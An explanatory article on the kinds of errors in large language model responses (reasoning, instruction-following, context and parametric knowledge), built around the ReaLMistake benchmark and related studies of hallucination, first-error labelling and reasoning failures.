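# Types of error in large language model responses: reasoning, instructions, context and stored knowledge

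## The four kinds of error and the parts of a model they come from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and people use them to summarise documents, solve problems, write code and look up facts. A model may make an arithmetic mistake, exceed a length limit, misquote a document supplied with the question, or state a false date. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) sorts such errors into four kinds and introduces ReaLMistake, a dataset of 900 responses labelled with them. Each kind corresponds to something a model uses to produce an answer.

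### What a model receives, holds and produces

A user's prompt contains instructions, such as what to do, how long the answer should be and what to leave out. It may also contain context, meaning text that the model should draw on, such as a report, a contract or a web page that a search tool has fetched. In current systems, context can also include files the model has opened, the output of other programs and earlier messages in the conversation. The model receives the instructions and context as one stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to supply models with information, defines context as the whole visible sequence (x₁, …, xₙ), including the instructions. Kamoi and colleagues count a broken instruction and a misread document as separate failures, so from here on "context" excludes the instructions.

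The model also has knowledge that is not in the prompt. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and stores facts in them. Parametric knowledge (Kamoi and colleagues write "parameterized knowledge") is the facts the model can produce from those weights without looking anything up. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that this knowledge can be incomplete or out of date, and that retraining a model to correct it is expensive. These drawbacks are much of the reason people supply context.

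The model produces an answer from these ingredients, often after writing out intermediate steps, known as thinking. Reasoning is how the model gets from one step to the next, and it can fail even when all the ingredients are right.

Here is an invented prompt that needs all of this:

> Report: The Northgate shop sold 120 units in March and 150 units in April.
>
> In one sentence, give the percentage growth in sales, using only the figures in the report. In a second sentence, name the capital of Australia.

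The report is the context. The two requests are the instructions, and they set limits that anyone can check. The report doesn't give the capital of Australia, so that answer has to come from parametric knowledge. The growth figure takes a little reasoning, since sales rose by 150 − 120 = 30 units and 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25. A correct response would be "Sales grew by 25%. The capital of Australia is Canberra."

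### One faulty response for each kind

Kamoi and colleagues classify errors by which of four criteria a response fails to meet: Reasoning Correctness, Instruction-Following, Context-Faithfulness and Parameterized Knowledge.

| Faulty response | Kind of error | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose by 30 units, from 120 to 150, which is growth of 20%. The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Reasoning error | The steps from the figures to the answer |
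| "Sales were 120 units in March. They were 150 in April. That is growth of 25%. The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Instruction-following failure | The instructions in the prompt |
| "Sales grew by 50%, from 120 units to 180. The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Context error | The report in the prompt |
| "Sales grew by 25%. The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Parametric knowledge error | Facts stored in the weights |

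The 20% comes from dividing 30 by 150, the later month's figure, but growth is measured against the earlier month's. Although every figure taken from the report is correct, the conclusion does not follow from them. A reasoning error is any step or conclusion that does not follow from what precedes it, including a miscalculation. The criterion covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, so a response that reached 25% through two bad steps that cancel out would still fail.

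An instruction-following failure is a response that breaks a requirement stated in the prompt. Everything in the response with four sentences is true, and it fails only because the user asked for the growth in one sentence and got it in three. Researchers use "instruction-following" loosely, sometimes to mean general helpfulness, but Kamoi and colleagues restrict it to requirements that the prompt mentions explicitly. Under their definition, leaving out a chart that the user would have liked but never asked for is not an instruction-following failure.

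The 50% response divides correctly, since 60 ÷ 120 is a half, but it relies on a figure of 180 that does not appear in the report. A response makes a context error when it should rest on the supplied context but contradicts, misreads, ignores or adds to it. Suppose Northgate were a famous chain, and the model's training data held a different April figure, 160. A response that used this figure and reported growth of 33% would break the instruction to use only the report, so it could also be seen as an instruction error. Kamoi and colleagues still class it as a context error because, under their criterion, stored knowledge should not affect an answer that the prompt restricts to the supplied text.

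Answering 160 would still be a context error if 160 were the true figure. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting such errors, gives an example in which the context states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the context. Conversely, a model that faithfully repeats a mistake in the report has made no context error.

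Naming Sydney as Australia's capital is a parametric knowledge error, a false factual statement made from the model's own stored knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues studied models with no access to outside resources, so these errors could not have come from retrieved pages. If a model can search the web, a false capital might come from its weights or from an inaccurate page, and only a record of what it retrieved would show which.

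A single response can contain more than one kind of error. One task in ReaLMistake was to write a mathematics problem about relative speed on a circular track and solve it. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote a problem that did not involve relative speed, then miscalculated the rider's speed in the solution. The annotator labelled both errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Each answer is a parametric knowledge error, and arguably also an instruction-following error, because the model had been told to respond only if it knew.

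Kamoi and colleagues claim that the four criteria cover all objective errors that come from the components of inference, which they list as instructions and context in the input, reasoning, and knowledge in the parameters. The criteria do not cover every error that most readers would agree on. Grammar mistakes, for example, fit none of the four, and the researchers removed such cases from the dataset.

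The link from a label to a component is also looser than the table suggests, because annotators see only the response and have to infer what happened inside the model. The 180 might be a misreading of the report, or a number that the weights associate with some other shop. *Lost-in-the-Later*, a 2025 paper on how far models rely on supplied text, uses a purely behavioural definition, in which whatever the input context entails is contextual knowledge and any other output is parametric knowledge. By that rule "Canberra" is parametric, but so are the stray 180 and the miscalculated 20%, although neither is necessarily stored in the weights as a fact about Northgate. The four-way division handles these cases better because it has separate categories for bad arithmetic and misreading, but it still sorts responses by the standard they fail rather than by the component that caused the error.

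### Errors that people can agree on

The classification covers only what Kamoi and colleagues call objective errors, which people can detect without ambiguity, answering yes or no, and with high agreement between annotators. The sales example was built to fit this definition. Two careful readers will give the same answers when asked whether 180 is in the report and whether 30 ÷ 120 is equal to 20%.

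If the request were instead "Summarise the report for the owner", one response might give only the growth rate and another both monthly totals. Readers will disagree about whether the first leaves out something important, and neither side is making a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues use summarisation as their example of a task to avoid, because part of judging a summary is judging its "relevance", or whether it selects the important content of the source. People can still settle whether a summary contradicts the source by checking the source.

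They left out matters of taste because they wanted to test automatic error detectors. If people cannot agree that a response is wrong, nobody can tell whether a detector was right to flag it. Many other evaluations avoid this problem by having a judge pick the better of two responses. That works for comparing models but is not much use to someone who has one response and must decide whether to reject it.

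Even within the four kinds of error, some judgements are more objective than others. Logical validity has a clear definition. Instruction-following can be judged objectively only when the requirement is objective, as with "in one sentence" but not "in a friendly tone". For facts, Kamoi and colleagues rely mainly on precedent, noting that earlier studies also used simple right-or-wrong labels for factual mistakes. But Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) warn in *HalluLens* that the reference for factual truth "can be difficult to define and even controversial at times". The capital of Australia is easy to establish, but other facts are less clear. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, mark the statement that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as false, on the ground that Edison improved earlier designs, though many readers would have accepted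 it.

The restriction leaves out matters of taste, which matter in much of what people want from a model. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that future work could average several annotators' judgements on ambiguous cases, though this would be expensive and the annotators would have to be representative of people in general.

### Where "hallucination" falls

Many of these errors are commonly called "hallucinations", but researchers do not agree on what the word means. In early work on text generation, it meant output unfaithful to a provided source, such as a machine-written summary that contradicts the article, which is a context error. When models began to answer questions without a source, the word came to cover false facts as well. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that the proportion of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021, and that most papers on the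 subject measure a single error rate without separating the types of error.

In its widest sense, "hallucination" covers everything in the table above. Huang and colleagues divide it into factuality and faithfulness, and then divide faithfulness into inconsistency with the instruction, with the context and within the response's own logic. In one of their examples, a model is asked to translate an English question into Spanish and answers the question instead. In another, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly gets to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. *HAD* (2025), a more recent taxonomy, also counts a missed requirement on format, length or tone as hallucination.

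Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for plausible falsehoods, which they treat as a special case of error. By that definition, the four-sentence response about Northgate would not be a hallucination, since it contains nothing false. Their definition still covers several of the four kinds of error. It includes the invented birthdays and also a miscount, which is a reasoning error under the four-way division. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although there is only one.

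Bang and colleagues use yet another definition of hallucination, as output inconsistent with what the model had access to. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if it conflicts with the input context and *extrinsic* if it conflicts with the training data. Intrinsic hallucination is close to "context error", but extrinsic hallucination matches parametric knowledge error less well. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says in late 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. It is still a parametric knowledge error, because the definition of that error depends only on whether the statement is false and where it came from.

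Nearly all these usages put context errors and parametric knowledge errors under one name. An example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) shows the problem with this. A passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true of the real world but fails as an answer based on the passage. An evaluator has to choose which of the two to judge the reply against before deciding whether it is a hallucination, and the four-way division makes that choice explicit.

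These errors also need different remedies. Supplying a document can make up for a missing fact, but it does not by itself help a model that misreads documents.

Developers have started to report the two separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one measure for "input hallucination", which means misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier user messages, and another for factual hallucination, which uses questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models did. On the factual questions, it gave both more wrong answers and more right answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5, because it declined to answer less often. The two tests differ too much to compare the sizes of these changes, but a single hallucination score would have hidden that one kind of hallucination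 fell while the other rose.

### Counting errors

The error rate is the fraction of all responses that contain an error, or an error of a given kind. Kalai and colleagues give it a formal version. They split the set of plausible texts into errors *E* and valid texts *V*, and treat the model as a probability distribution p̂ over both:

err = p̂(*E*) = Pr[*x* ∈ *E*], with *x* drawn from p̂.

In practice, researchers estimate the error rate by collecting responses and counting the errors. They must also decide whether "I don't know" counts as a valid response. If it does, as Kalai and colleagues usually assume, a model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero. In the Northgate example, the same answer would be an instruction-following failure, because the user asked for a number that is available from the report.

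The error share is the fraction of failed responses that contain a given kind of error. Suppose a model answers the Northgate prompt 200 times and gets 80 responses wrong, 20 of them with a context error. The overall error rate is 40%, the rate of context errors is 10%, and their share is 25%. If a newer model gets 20 of 200 responses wrong, 10 of them with a context error, the rate of context errors halves to 5% but their share doubles to 50%. A rising share therefore does not show that a model has become worse at reading its context. Shares can also add up to more than 100%, because one response can contain two kinds of error.

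A detector is a person or program that flags responses as wrong. Its precision is the fraction of flagged responses that are wrong, and its recall is the fraction of wrong responses that it flags. If a detector flags 40 of the first model's 200 responses, and 36 of those 40 are among the 80 wrong responses, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Its flags are usually correct, but it misses more than half of the wrong responses.

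An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels another model's response. Anthropic measured input hallucination this way, with Claude Mythos 5 scoring each model's behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. A judge can make any of the four kinds of error while grading. For example, the problem GPT-4 wrote for the circular-track task in ReaLMistake did not involve relative speed, which was one of the requirements. Claude 3 Opus, the detector, went through the list of requirements, stated that the problem did involve relative speed, and passed the response as free of errors.

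## How the ReaLMistake benchmark collected and labelled errors

ReaLMistake is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems. Kamoi and colleagues built it to test error detectors, so they needed many responses that people would agree were wrong. Existing tests were a poor source of these because by early 2024 the best models rarely made mistakes on primary-school arithmetic, and questions that need a specialist or a very long document would have been too hard for the annotators to check. Some earlier datasets were built by telling a model to make mistakes, but a detector that catches deliberate mistakes may miss natural ones.

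Kamoi and colleagues designed three tasks around skills that earlier studies had found difficult for models, namely following requirements, comparing texts and noticing small mistakes. The inputs are no longer than a few hundred words and require no knowledge beyond high-school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia. They intended each task to produce reasoning errors and one other kind of error.

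### Three tasks built to produce errors

In the maths task, the model must write a word problem that meets a list of requirements and then solve it. It can miss a requirement, which is an instruction-following failure, or make a mistake in the solution, which is a reasoning error.

The requirements came from AQuA, a 2017 dataset of algebra word problems with worked solutions. For each AQuA problem, a script recorded which types of number appeared in the question and in the solution, and GPT-4 listed seven more properties, such as a key phrase or the mathematical operations involved. The researchers turned two to four of these nine properties into requirements for a new problem, keeping only objective ones. The most common requirement, found in 63.2% of prompts, restricts the types of number allowed in the solution.

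Every prompt also includes the same seven general requirements, so a prompt with four specific requirements has eleven in total. For example, the problem must be answerable and contain no information the solver doesn't need, and the solution must not end with a check of the answer.

The circular-track prompt is one of these. The problem had to involve relative speed and include the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". GPT-4 wrote a problem asking how far Marla runs in 2.5 hours on a 400-metre track and correctly answered 32 kilometres. The annotator still marked the response as an instruction-following failure, because it had no relative speed, no rounding to a whole number and no number with two decimal places, all of which the annotator took the prompt to require. The prompt is somewhat inconsistent, since it asks for a solution that rounds off but forbids approximation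 in its general requirements.

In the fact-checking task, the model receives a sentence from Wikipedia and evidence from web pages. It must check every piece of information in the sentence, cite the lines that support it, and end with a verdict. The model can misread or overlook evidence, which is a context error, or draw a bad conclusion from evidence it read correctly.

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already paired Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite and labelled each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported. In its development set, 54.7% of the sentences were only partially supported. ReaLMistake counts these as "not supported", so a model often has to find one unsupported detail in an otherwise supported sentence. The evidence also seldom repeats the claim in similar words, and 68% of a sample of 50 WiCE claims needed some inference from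 the evidence. The web pages averaged about 120 sentences, which was too long for ReaLMistake, so its prompts use an excerpt that combines the supporting sentences with randomly chosen ones.

The third task asks factual questions without supplying any text to answer them from. Some of the questions contain a false statement, and the model is told to call those unanswerable. A model that overlooks the false statement makes a parametric knowledge error, while one that notices it but draws the wrong conclusion makes a reasoning error.

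These questions come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions from Wikipedia articles. Most of them need facts from more than one article. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. To answer it, a reader must first work out that this was the singer Andrew Wood and then find that Wood had been in Malfunkshun.

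Kamoi and colleagues removed the supporting paragraphs and tried to make the questions unanswerable in three ways, each applied to a third of them:

- GPT-4 added a correct detail containing a number, then altered the number slightly.
- GPT-4 added a correct detail and altered something else in it, such as a noun or an adjective.
- The prompt told the model to assume an earlier date, set one year before a year mentioned in the source paragraphs, and to treat anything that required later knowledge as unanswerable.

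Every question has an assumed date, but the researchers used the date to try to make questions unanswerable only in the third group. None of these methods always worked. For example, the chosen year might have nothing to do with the answer. Some questions therefore remained answerable, so annotators had to check every question against Wikipedia or another reliable source.

One question asks in which era the Norwegian composer "for whom the Grieg crater on Mars is named" was active. The crater is on Mercury, so the correct response is that the question is unanswerable. GPT-4 answered that Edvard Grieg composed in the Romantic era, which is true, but it did not correct the false statement about the crater.

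### Labelling 900 responses

Kamoi and colleagues collected the responses in February 2024 from OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 (the June 2023 version) and Llama 2 70B. For each task, they kept 140 responses from GPT-4 and 160 from Llama 2, for a total of 900. Both models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next token.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses. They worked from nine pages of instructions and practised on five difficult cases per task, with feedback. Those who made major mistakes practised on five more. The training took about two weeks. For each response, an annotator recorded whether it contained an error and which kinds, and wrote an explanation. A second annotator verified the work. The labelling took about 90 hours, or six minutes per response.

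Annotators could also answer "not sure", for example if a mistake was too minor to count or the prompt was invalid. The researchers removed these cases, along with errors outside the four kinds. They removed only 3.8% of cases in total, which they take as evidence that the tasks suit objective labelling. The low removal rate is weaker evidence that the four kinds cover errors in general, because the researchers had designed the tasks around those kinds.

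Kamoi and colleagues measured agreement by scoring three annotators on 35 responses from each task and model, 210 in all. They used F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is given here as a percentage. The annotators averaged 95.7. On Llama 2's responses they scored 98.3 for maths and 100 for both fact-checking and the questions. On GPT-4's they scored 90.0 for maths, 95.5 for fact-checking and 90.5 for the questions.

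For comparison, someone who marked all of Llama 2's maths responses wrong without reading them would have perfect recall, a precision of 80% and an F1 of about 89, because about 80% of those responses were wrong. GPT-4's errors were harder for people to spot. On its maths responses, the annotators' precision was 100% but their recall was 81.8%, so they never flagged a correct response but missed nearly a fifth of the wrong ones.

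### How often the two models failed

Of the 900 responses, 649 (72%) contain at least one error. The table gives the rates of the two kinds of error that each task was designed to produce.

| Task | Model | Reasoning errors | Other intended kind | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | GPT-4 | 25.0% | 57.1% (instruction-following) | 62.1% |
| Writing maths problems | Llama 2 70B | 51.2% | 67.5% (instruction-following) | 80.0% |
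| Checking claims | GPT-4 | 25.7% | 45.0% (context) | 62.9% |
| Checking claims | Llama 2 70B | 56.9% | 45.6% (context) | 80.6% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions | GPT-4 | 22.1% | 40.7% (parametric knowledge) | 62.1% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions | Llama 2 70B | 48.1% | 48.1% (parametric knowledge) | 81.2% |

Instruction-following failures also turned up outside the maths task. In fact-checking, they affected 5.7% of GPT-4's responses and 44.4% of Llama 2's.

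Llama 2 made reasoning errors about twice as often as GPT-4 on every task, a gap too large to attribute to chance with samples of this size. In fact-checking, the two models made context errors equally often. The difference in parametric knowledge errors, about seven percentage points, could be due to chance. GPT-4's advantage on these tasks therefore came mostly from better reasoning and following instructions more closely.

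The rates for the separate kinds add up to more than the rate for any error, so some responses carry more than one label. For the maths task, the overlap follows from the figures in the table. Adding the reasoning errors to the instruction-following failures counts every response with both labels twice, so if each faulty response has at least one of these labels,

both = reasoning + instruction-following − any error = 25.0% + 57.1% − 62.1% = 20.0%.

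GPT-4's 140 maths responses therefore divide up as follows:

| Labels on the response | Number | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 52 | 37.1% |
| Both | 28 | 20.0% |
| Reasoning only | 7 | 5.0% |
| No error | 53 | 37.9% |

Kamoi and colleagues report no context or knowledge errors for this task. If a few faulty responses had neither of the other two labels, the overlap between those labels would be larger than 20%.

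GPT-4 wrote a problem that met all the requirements but solved it wrongly in only seven cases. Of its 35 responses with a reasoning error, 28 (80%) also broke a requirement, compared with 57% of its maths responses overall, probably because a badly constructed problem is hard to solve correctly. Llama 2 made both kinds of error in 62 responses, or 38.8% of all its maths responses.

Three kinds of error occur in fact-checking, so we cannot work out from the totals how many responses contain any given pair. But multiple labels were common, since Llama 2's 129 faulty responses have 235 labels, an average of 1.8 each.

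The general requirements help to explain why instruction-following failures were so common in the maths task. If a model had an independent 7.4% chance of breaking each of eleven requirements, its chance of breaking at least one would be 1 − 0.926¹¹, or about 57%, which matches GPT-4's rate. The same model would have failed much less often with a shorter list.

These figures do not estimate how often models make errors in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would produce errors. Most people do not give a chatbot eleven requirements for a maths problem or deliberately include a false statement in a question. The figures also do not describe current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4-0613 and Llama 2 70B.

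The mix of errors also depends on the choice of tasks. Across all 900 responses, 39% contain a reasoning error, 15% a context error and 15% a parametric knowledge error. All three tasks were designed to produce reasoning errors, but only one supplies evidence and only one tests recall. A benchmark with two fact-checking tasks and no maths task would produce a different mix from the same models.

### Rules for borderline cases

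Many faulty responses could reasonably fit more than one error category, so the annotators' instructions include rules for deciding. These rules often depend on what the prompt mentions.

If a model writes a maths problem that has no answer, the rules count this as an instruction-following failure, because the prompt says that the problem must be "valid and answerable". The mistake could also be seen as bad reasoning about how the quantities fit together.

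The rules for unnecessary steps in a solution show more clearly how the labels depend on the prompt. If the model solves the problem a second way or checks its final answer, it has failed to follow instructions, because the prompt forbids both. Any other unnatural and unnecessary step counts as a reasoning error. Checking an answer is usually good practice, so if the prompt didn't forbid it, the same response would probably get a different error label or none.

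In fact-checking, the rules distinguish misreading the evidence, which is a context error, from drawing an unsupported inference from it, which is a reasoning error. One claim is that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence, a BBC page, describes Adams as a former captain of the Widnes team. It would be a context error for a response to state that he had captained Castleford, and a reasoning error to note the Widnes captaincy correctly but conclude that he must have been born there. The distinction is easy to apply when a response spells out its steps. When a response says only that a particular line confirms the birthplace, an annotator has to guess which error it made.

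Failing to check part of the claim counts as a context error, even if the response's final verdict is right, because under the rules the claim is part of the context along with the evidence. But the prompt also includes an instruction to check every piece of information, so the omission could just as well count as an instruction-following failure.

For the factual questions, failing to notice a false statement in the question generally counts as a parametric knowledge error. If the model points out the false statement but does not call the question unanswerable, that is a reasoning error. Ignoring the assumed date is an instruction-following error.

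Two of the rules for this task overlap. One counts any failure to point out a mistake in the question as a parametric knowledge error. The other counts a response as an instruction-following failure if it ignores the question's mistakes but makes no factual or reasoning mistake of its own. Answering the Grieg question with just "the Romantic era" would fall under both rules. GPT-4's actual answer falls under only the first, because it repeats the false claim that the crater is on Mars.

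Kamoi and colleagues publish six labelled responses in full, one for each task and model, and three of them seem to lack a label that the rules call for:

- GPT-4's response about Mick Adams has labels for reasoning and instruction-following. The annotator's explanation points out that the response never mentions Adams's age at death, which is part of the claim. An unchecked part of the claim should be a context error.
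- Llama 2's response to the same prompt has the same two labels. It says that the evidence does not give the age as 65, but the headline of the BBC page does. Missing a piece of evidence should also be a context error.
- Llama 2 called the Grieg question unanswerable, but on the ground that Grieg was already dead when the crater was named. The annotator labelled this a reasoning error. The response also places the crater on Mars, and the rules count a factual mistake as a parametric knowledge error even when the verdict is right.

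The annotators correctly judged all six responses to be wrong. Testing detectors with the benchmark mainly requires this yes-or-no judgement, which is also all that the F1 of 95.7 measures. The researchers added the kinds of error for analysis and give no comparable figure for how well annotators agreed on them. Six examples chosen as illustrations cannot show how common missing labels are in the full dataset. But if other responses have similar gaps, context errors and parametric knowledge errors are more common than the table shows, and different kinds of error occur together more often.

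## Reasoning errors

About 39% of the responses in ReaLMistake contain a reasoning error, but that one label covers several different mistakes. An invented problem shows what they look like:

> A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. The organisers give 40 seats to guests and sell the rest at £8 each. The show costs £1,000 to put on. If every ticket sells, does the show make a profit?

A correct response could reason as follows:

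1. The hall has 12 × 15 = 180 seats.
2. That leaves 180 − 40 = 140 seats to sell.
3. Sales come to 140 × £8 = £1,120.
4. £1,120 is more than £1,000, so the show makes a profit.

A model can go wrong here in at least five ways:

- It can miscalculate, for example by writing 12 × 15 = 160.
- It can draw an invalid inference, such as "the show makes a profit if every ticket sells, so it makes a loss if any ticket doesn't". In fact, 126 sales are enough for a profit.
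- It can make a false assumption, for example that a fifth of the sales goes in tax, which would leave only £896.
- It can skip a step, going straight from "the hall has 180 seats" to "so the show makes a profit".
- It can contradict its own steps, by working out sales of £1,120 and then concluding that the show makes a loss.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of step-by-step maths solutions, has a similar list. It classes miscalculations as mathematical errors, and invalid inferences and unwarranted assumptions as logical errors. Leaving out a necessary justification is a completeness error, and treating the £1,120 of sales as the profit would be a conceptual error.

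How much a solution needs to spell out is partly a matter of judgement. Few readers would object to a model combining the first two steps into 12 × 15 − 40 = 140, but most would want to see more than the number of seats before accepting that the show makes a profit.

### Marking the first error

Suppose the model writes 12 × 15 = 160. It then finds 120 seats to sell, works out sales of £960, and concludes that the show makes a loss. All three later results are wrong, but each follows correctly from the one before. One annotator might count four errors and another only one.

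ProcessBench avoids this disagreement by labeling only the earliest error, so nobody has to decide whether the later steps count as errors. If a solution has steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, its label is the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The label for the hall solution is 0.

Each wrong solution is labelled with only one error, so the shares of the different error types add up to 100%, unlike in ReaLMistake. The drawback is that later errors are not recorded. If the model miscounted the seats and then contradicted itself, only the miscount would appear in the results.

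The convention also works less well for reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. These models often try one approach and backtrack when it runs into a problem. If a model writes "160 seats. Wait, that should be 180" and then solves the problem correctly, its first error has no effect on the answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong steps in a model's reasoning contribute to its final answer. They collected 1,260 pieces of reasoning from five models, split them into steps and traced which earlier steps each one relied on. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

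Models often caught mistakes soon after making them. On average, they checked a recent step 19.1 times per piece of reasoning and a final answer 6.1 times. When a check led a model to replace a step, the original was already correct 64% of the time, but the replacement was correct 84% of the time.

A false statement in a model's thinking may also be deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false to show that it leads to an impossible result. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs, and an annotator who looked only for the first false statement would mark all of them as wrong.

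The figure of 79.6% may be too high, because Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to label most of the data. The model that traced connections between steps scored an F1 of only 0.646 on the reasoning that people had labelled. If it missed a connection, a wrong step that did affect the answer would look unused. The three reasoning models studied were also older open ones, including DeepSeek-R1. Even so, a wrong step in a model's thinking is weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

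### Types of first error in science and logic

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, applied the first-error convention outside mathematics. They collected 3,595 solutions that 15 models had written to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and assigned it to one of five types:

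- A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from the available information.
- A computational error is a miscalculation.
- A knowledge-based error relies on incorrect outside knowledge, such as a false scientific law.
- A factual error contradicts the problem, for example by placing John in London when the problem puts him in New York.
- "Others" covers everything else.

Only logical and computational errors are failures of inference. In the four-way division, knowledge-based errors count as parametric knowledge errors, and factual errors count as context errors. These two types make up 21.5% of the first errors in LSR-Ben, so a benchmark of "reasoning errors" can include many cases where the model reasoned correctly from a wrong fact.

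The table gives the share of each type among the first errors:

| Problems | Logical | Computational | Knowledge-based | Factual | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 44.1% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 12.3% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 28.6% | 46.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Biology | 26.2% | 4.7% | 43.5% | 5.8% | 19.9% |
| Computer science | 39.2% | 3.0% | 27.1% | 21.1% | 9.5% |
| Logic (range over five kinds) | 80.7–94.5% | 0–6.9% | 0–5.5% | 0.5–13.3% | 0–1.5% |
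| All problems | 65.1% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% |

The overall share of logical errors, 65.1%, is high partly because five of the nine sets of problems test logic. Some of those sets exclude outside knowledge by design, so a model has little opportunity to recall a fact incorrectly. The figures also don't measure how often models fail, because Sun and colleagues chose solutions so that about half would contain an error.

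Even trained annotators found some of these cases difficult. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could revise their judgments over two further rounds. One of the three annotators still dissented on 23.6% of the solutions in the final dataset. The researchers discarded about 15% of the original solutions, mostly because there was no majority or because annotators could not find the error behind a wrong answer. Models also had more trouble locating these errors than errors in mathematics. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 63.8 out of 100 on LSR-Ben, compared with 83.4 on ProcessBench.

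### A wider map of reasoning failures

Labelling steps shows where a response went wrong, but not whether the model would make the same mistake on other tasks. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on this question and classifies failures along two axes.

One way to classify reasoning errors is by the type of reasoning involved. Embodied reasoning deals with the physical world, for example predicting where an object will land. Informal reasoning covers intuitive and social judgements, while formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and programming.

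The other axis is the nature of the failure. A fundamental failure comes from how models are built and trained, and affects many tasks. The "reversal curse" is an example from formal reasoning. A model trained on the sentence "Jane Smith is the author of *The Blue Gate*" may be unable to say who wrote *The Blue Gate*. Researchers have traced this to training models to predict each word only from the words before it. BERT, an older model that learned from the words on both sides, did not have the problem.

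An application-specific failure affects a particular area in which people would expect a model to do well. In the social domain, researchers have tested whether models can infer a person's false beliefs. In one test, the model reads about a closed, mislabeled container and must say what a person who has not looked inside would expect to find. GPT-4 struggled with tasks of this kind that young children can do. Later models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, passed many of the standard tests but could still fail slightly altered versions.

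A robustness failure occurs when a model solves a problem but fails on a version that should be equally easy. Researchers have tested for this by changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions or the names of the characters in maths problems. Neither change affects the reasoning required, so a lower score suggests that the model was relying partly on the wording.

These categories overlap. Song and colleagues class false-belief failures as application-specific, but also as robustness failures because small changes in wording can sharply reduce scores. Their definition of a reasoning failure is wider than the one used for labelling steps because it includes answers that are factually wrong or irrelevant to the context. The reversal curse could equally be classed as a failure to retrieve a stored fact. Most of the studies they cite tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the survey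 is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how current models behave.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer. If a model miscalculates the hall's seats as 190, it will find 150 seats to sell and sales of £1,200, and correctly conclude that the show makes a profit. A model can also guess the right answer or remember it from its training data. In tests of reasoning over supplied text, *GRACE* (2026) found that 49.5% of responses with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. A test that scores only final answers counts all of these responses as correct.

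Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, looked for such cases in small open models. They wanted to know whether quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, changes how the model reasons. They gave five models 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, at three levels of precision, and had Llama 3.3 70B sort the 30,000 responses into six categories:

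| Category | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Right | Complete and sound |
| Hollow Convergence | Right | Incomplete, skipped or impossible to verify |
| Premise Hijacking | Wrong | Correct reasoning from a false assumption |
| Shortcut Collapse | Wrong | Missing steps or unjustified leaps |
| Overcounting | Wrong | Correct intermediate answer, then unnecessary further steps |
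| Confidence Snowballing | Wrong | One early error carried through otherwise correct steps |

At full precision, the rate of Hollow Convergence ranged from 15.9% to 32.0% across models. The rate was only 0.4% to 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, because getting the right number is hard without doing the calculation. It was highest on multiple-choice questions about logic and science, where a model can pick the right option without working out the answer.

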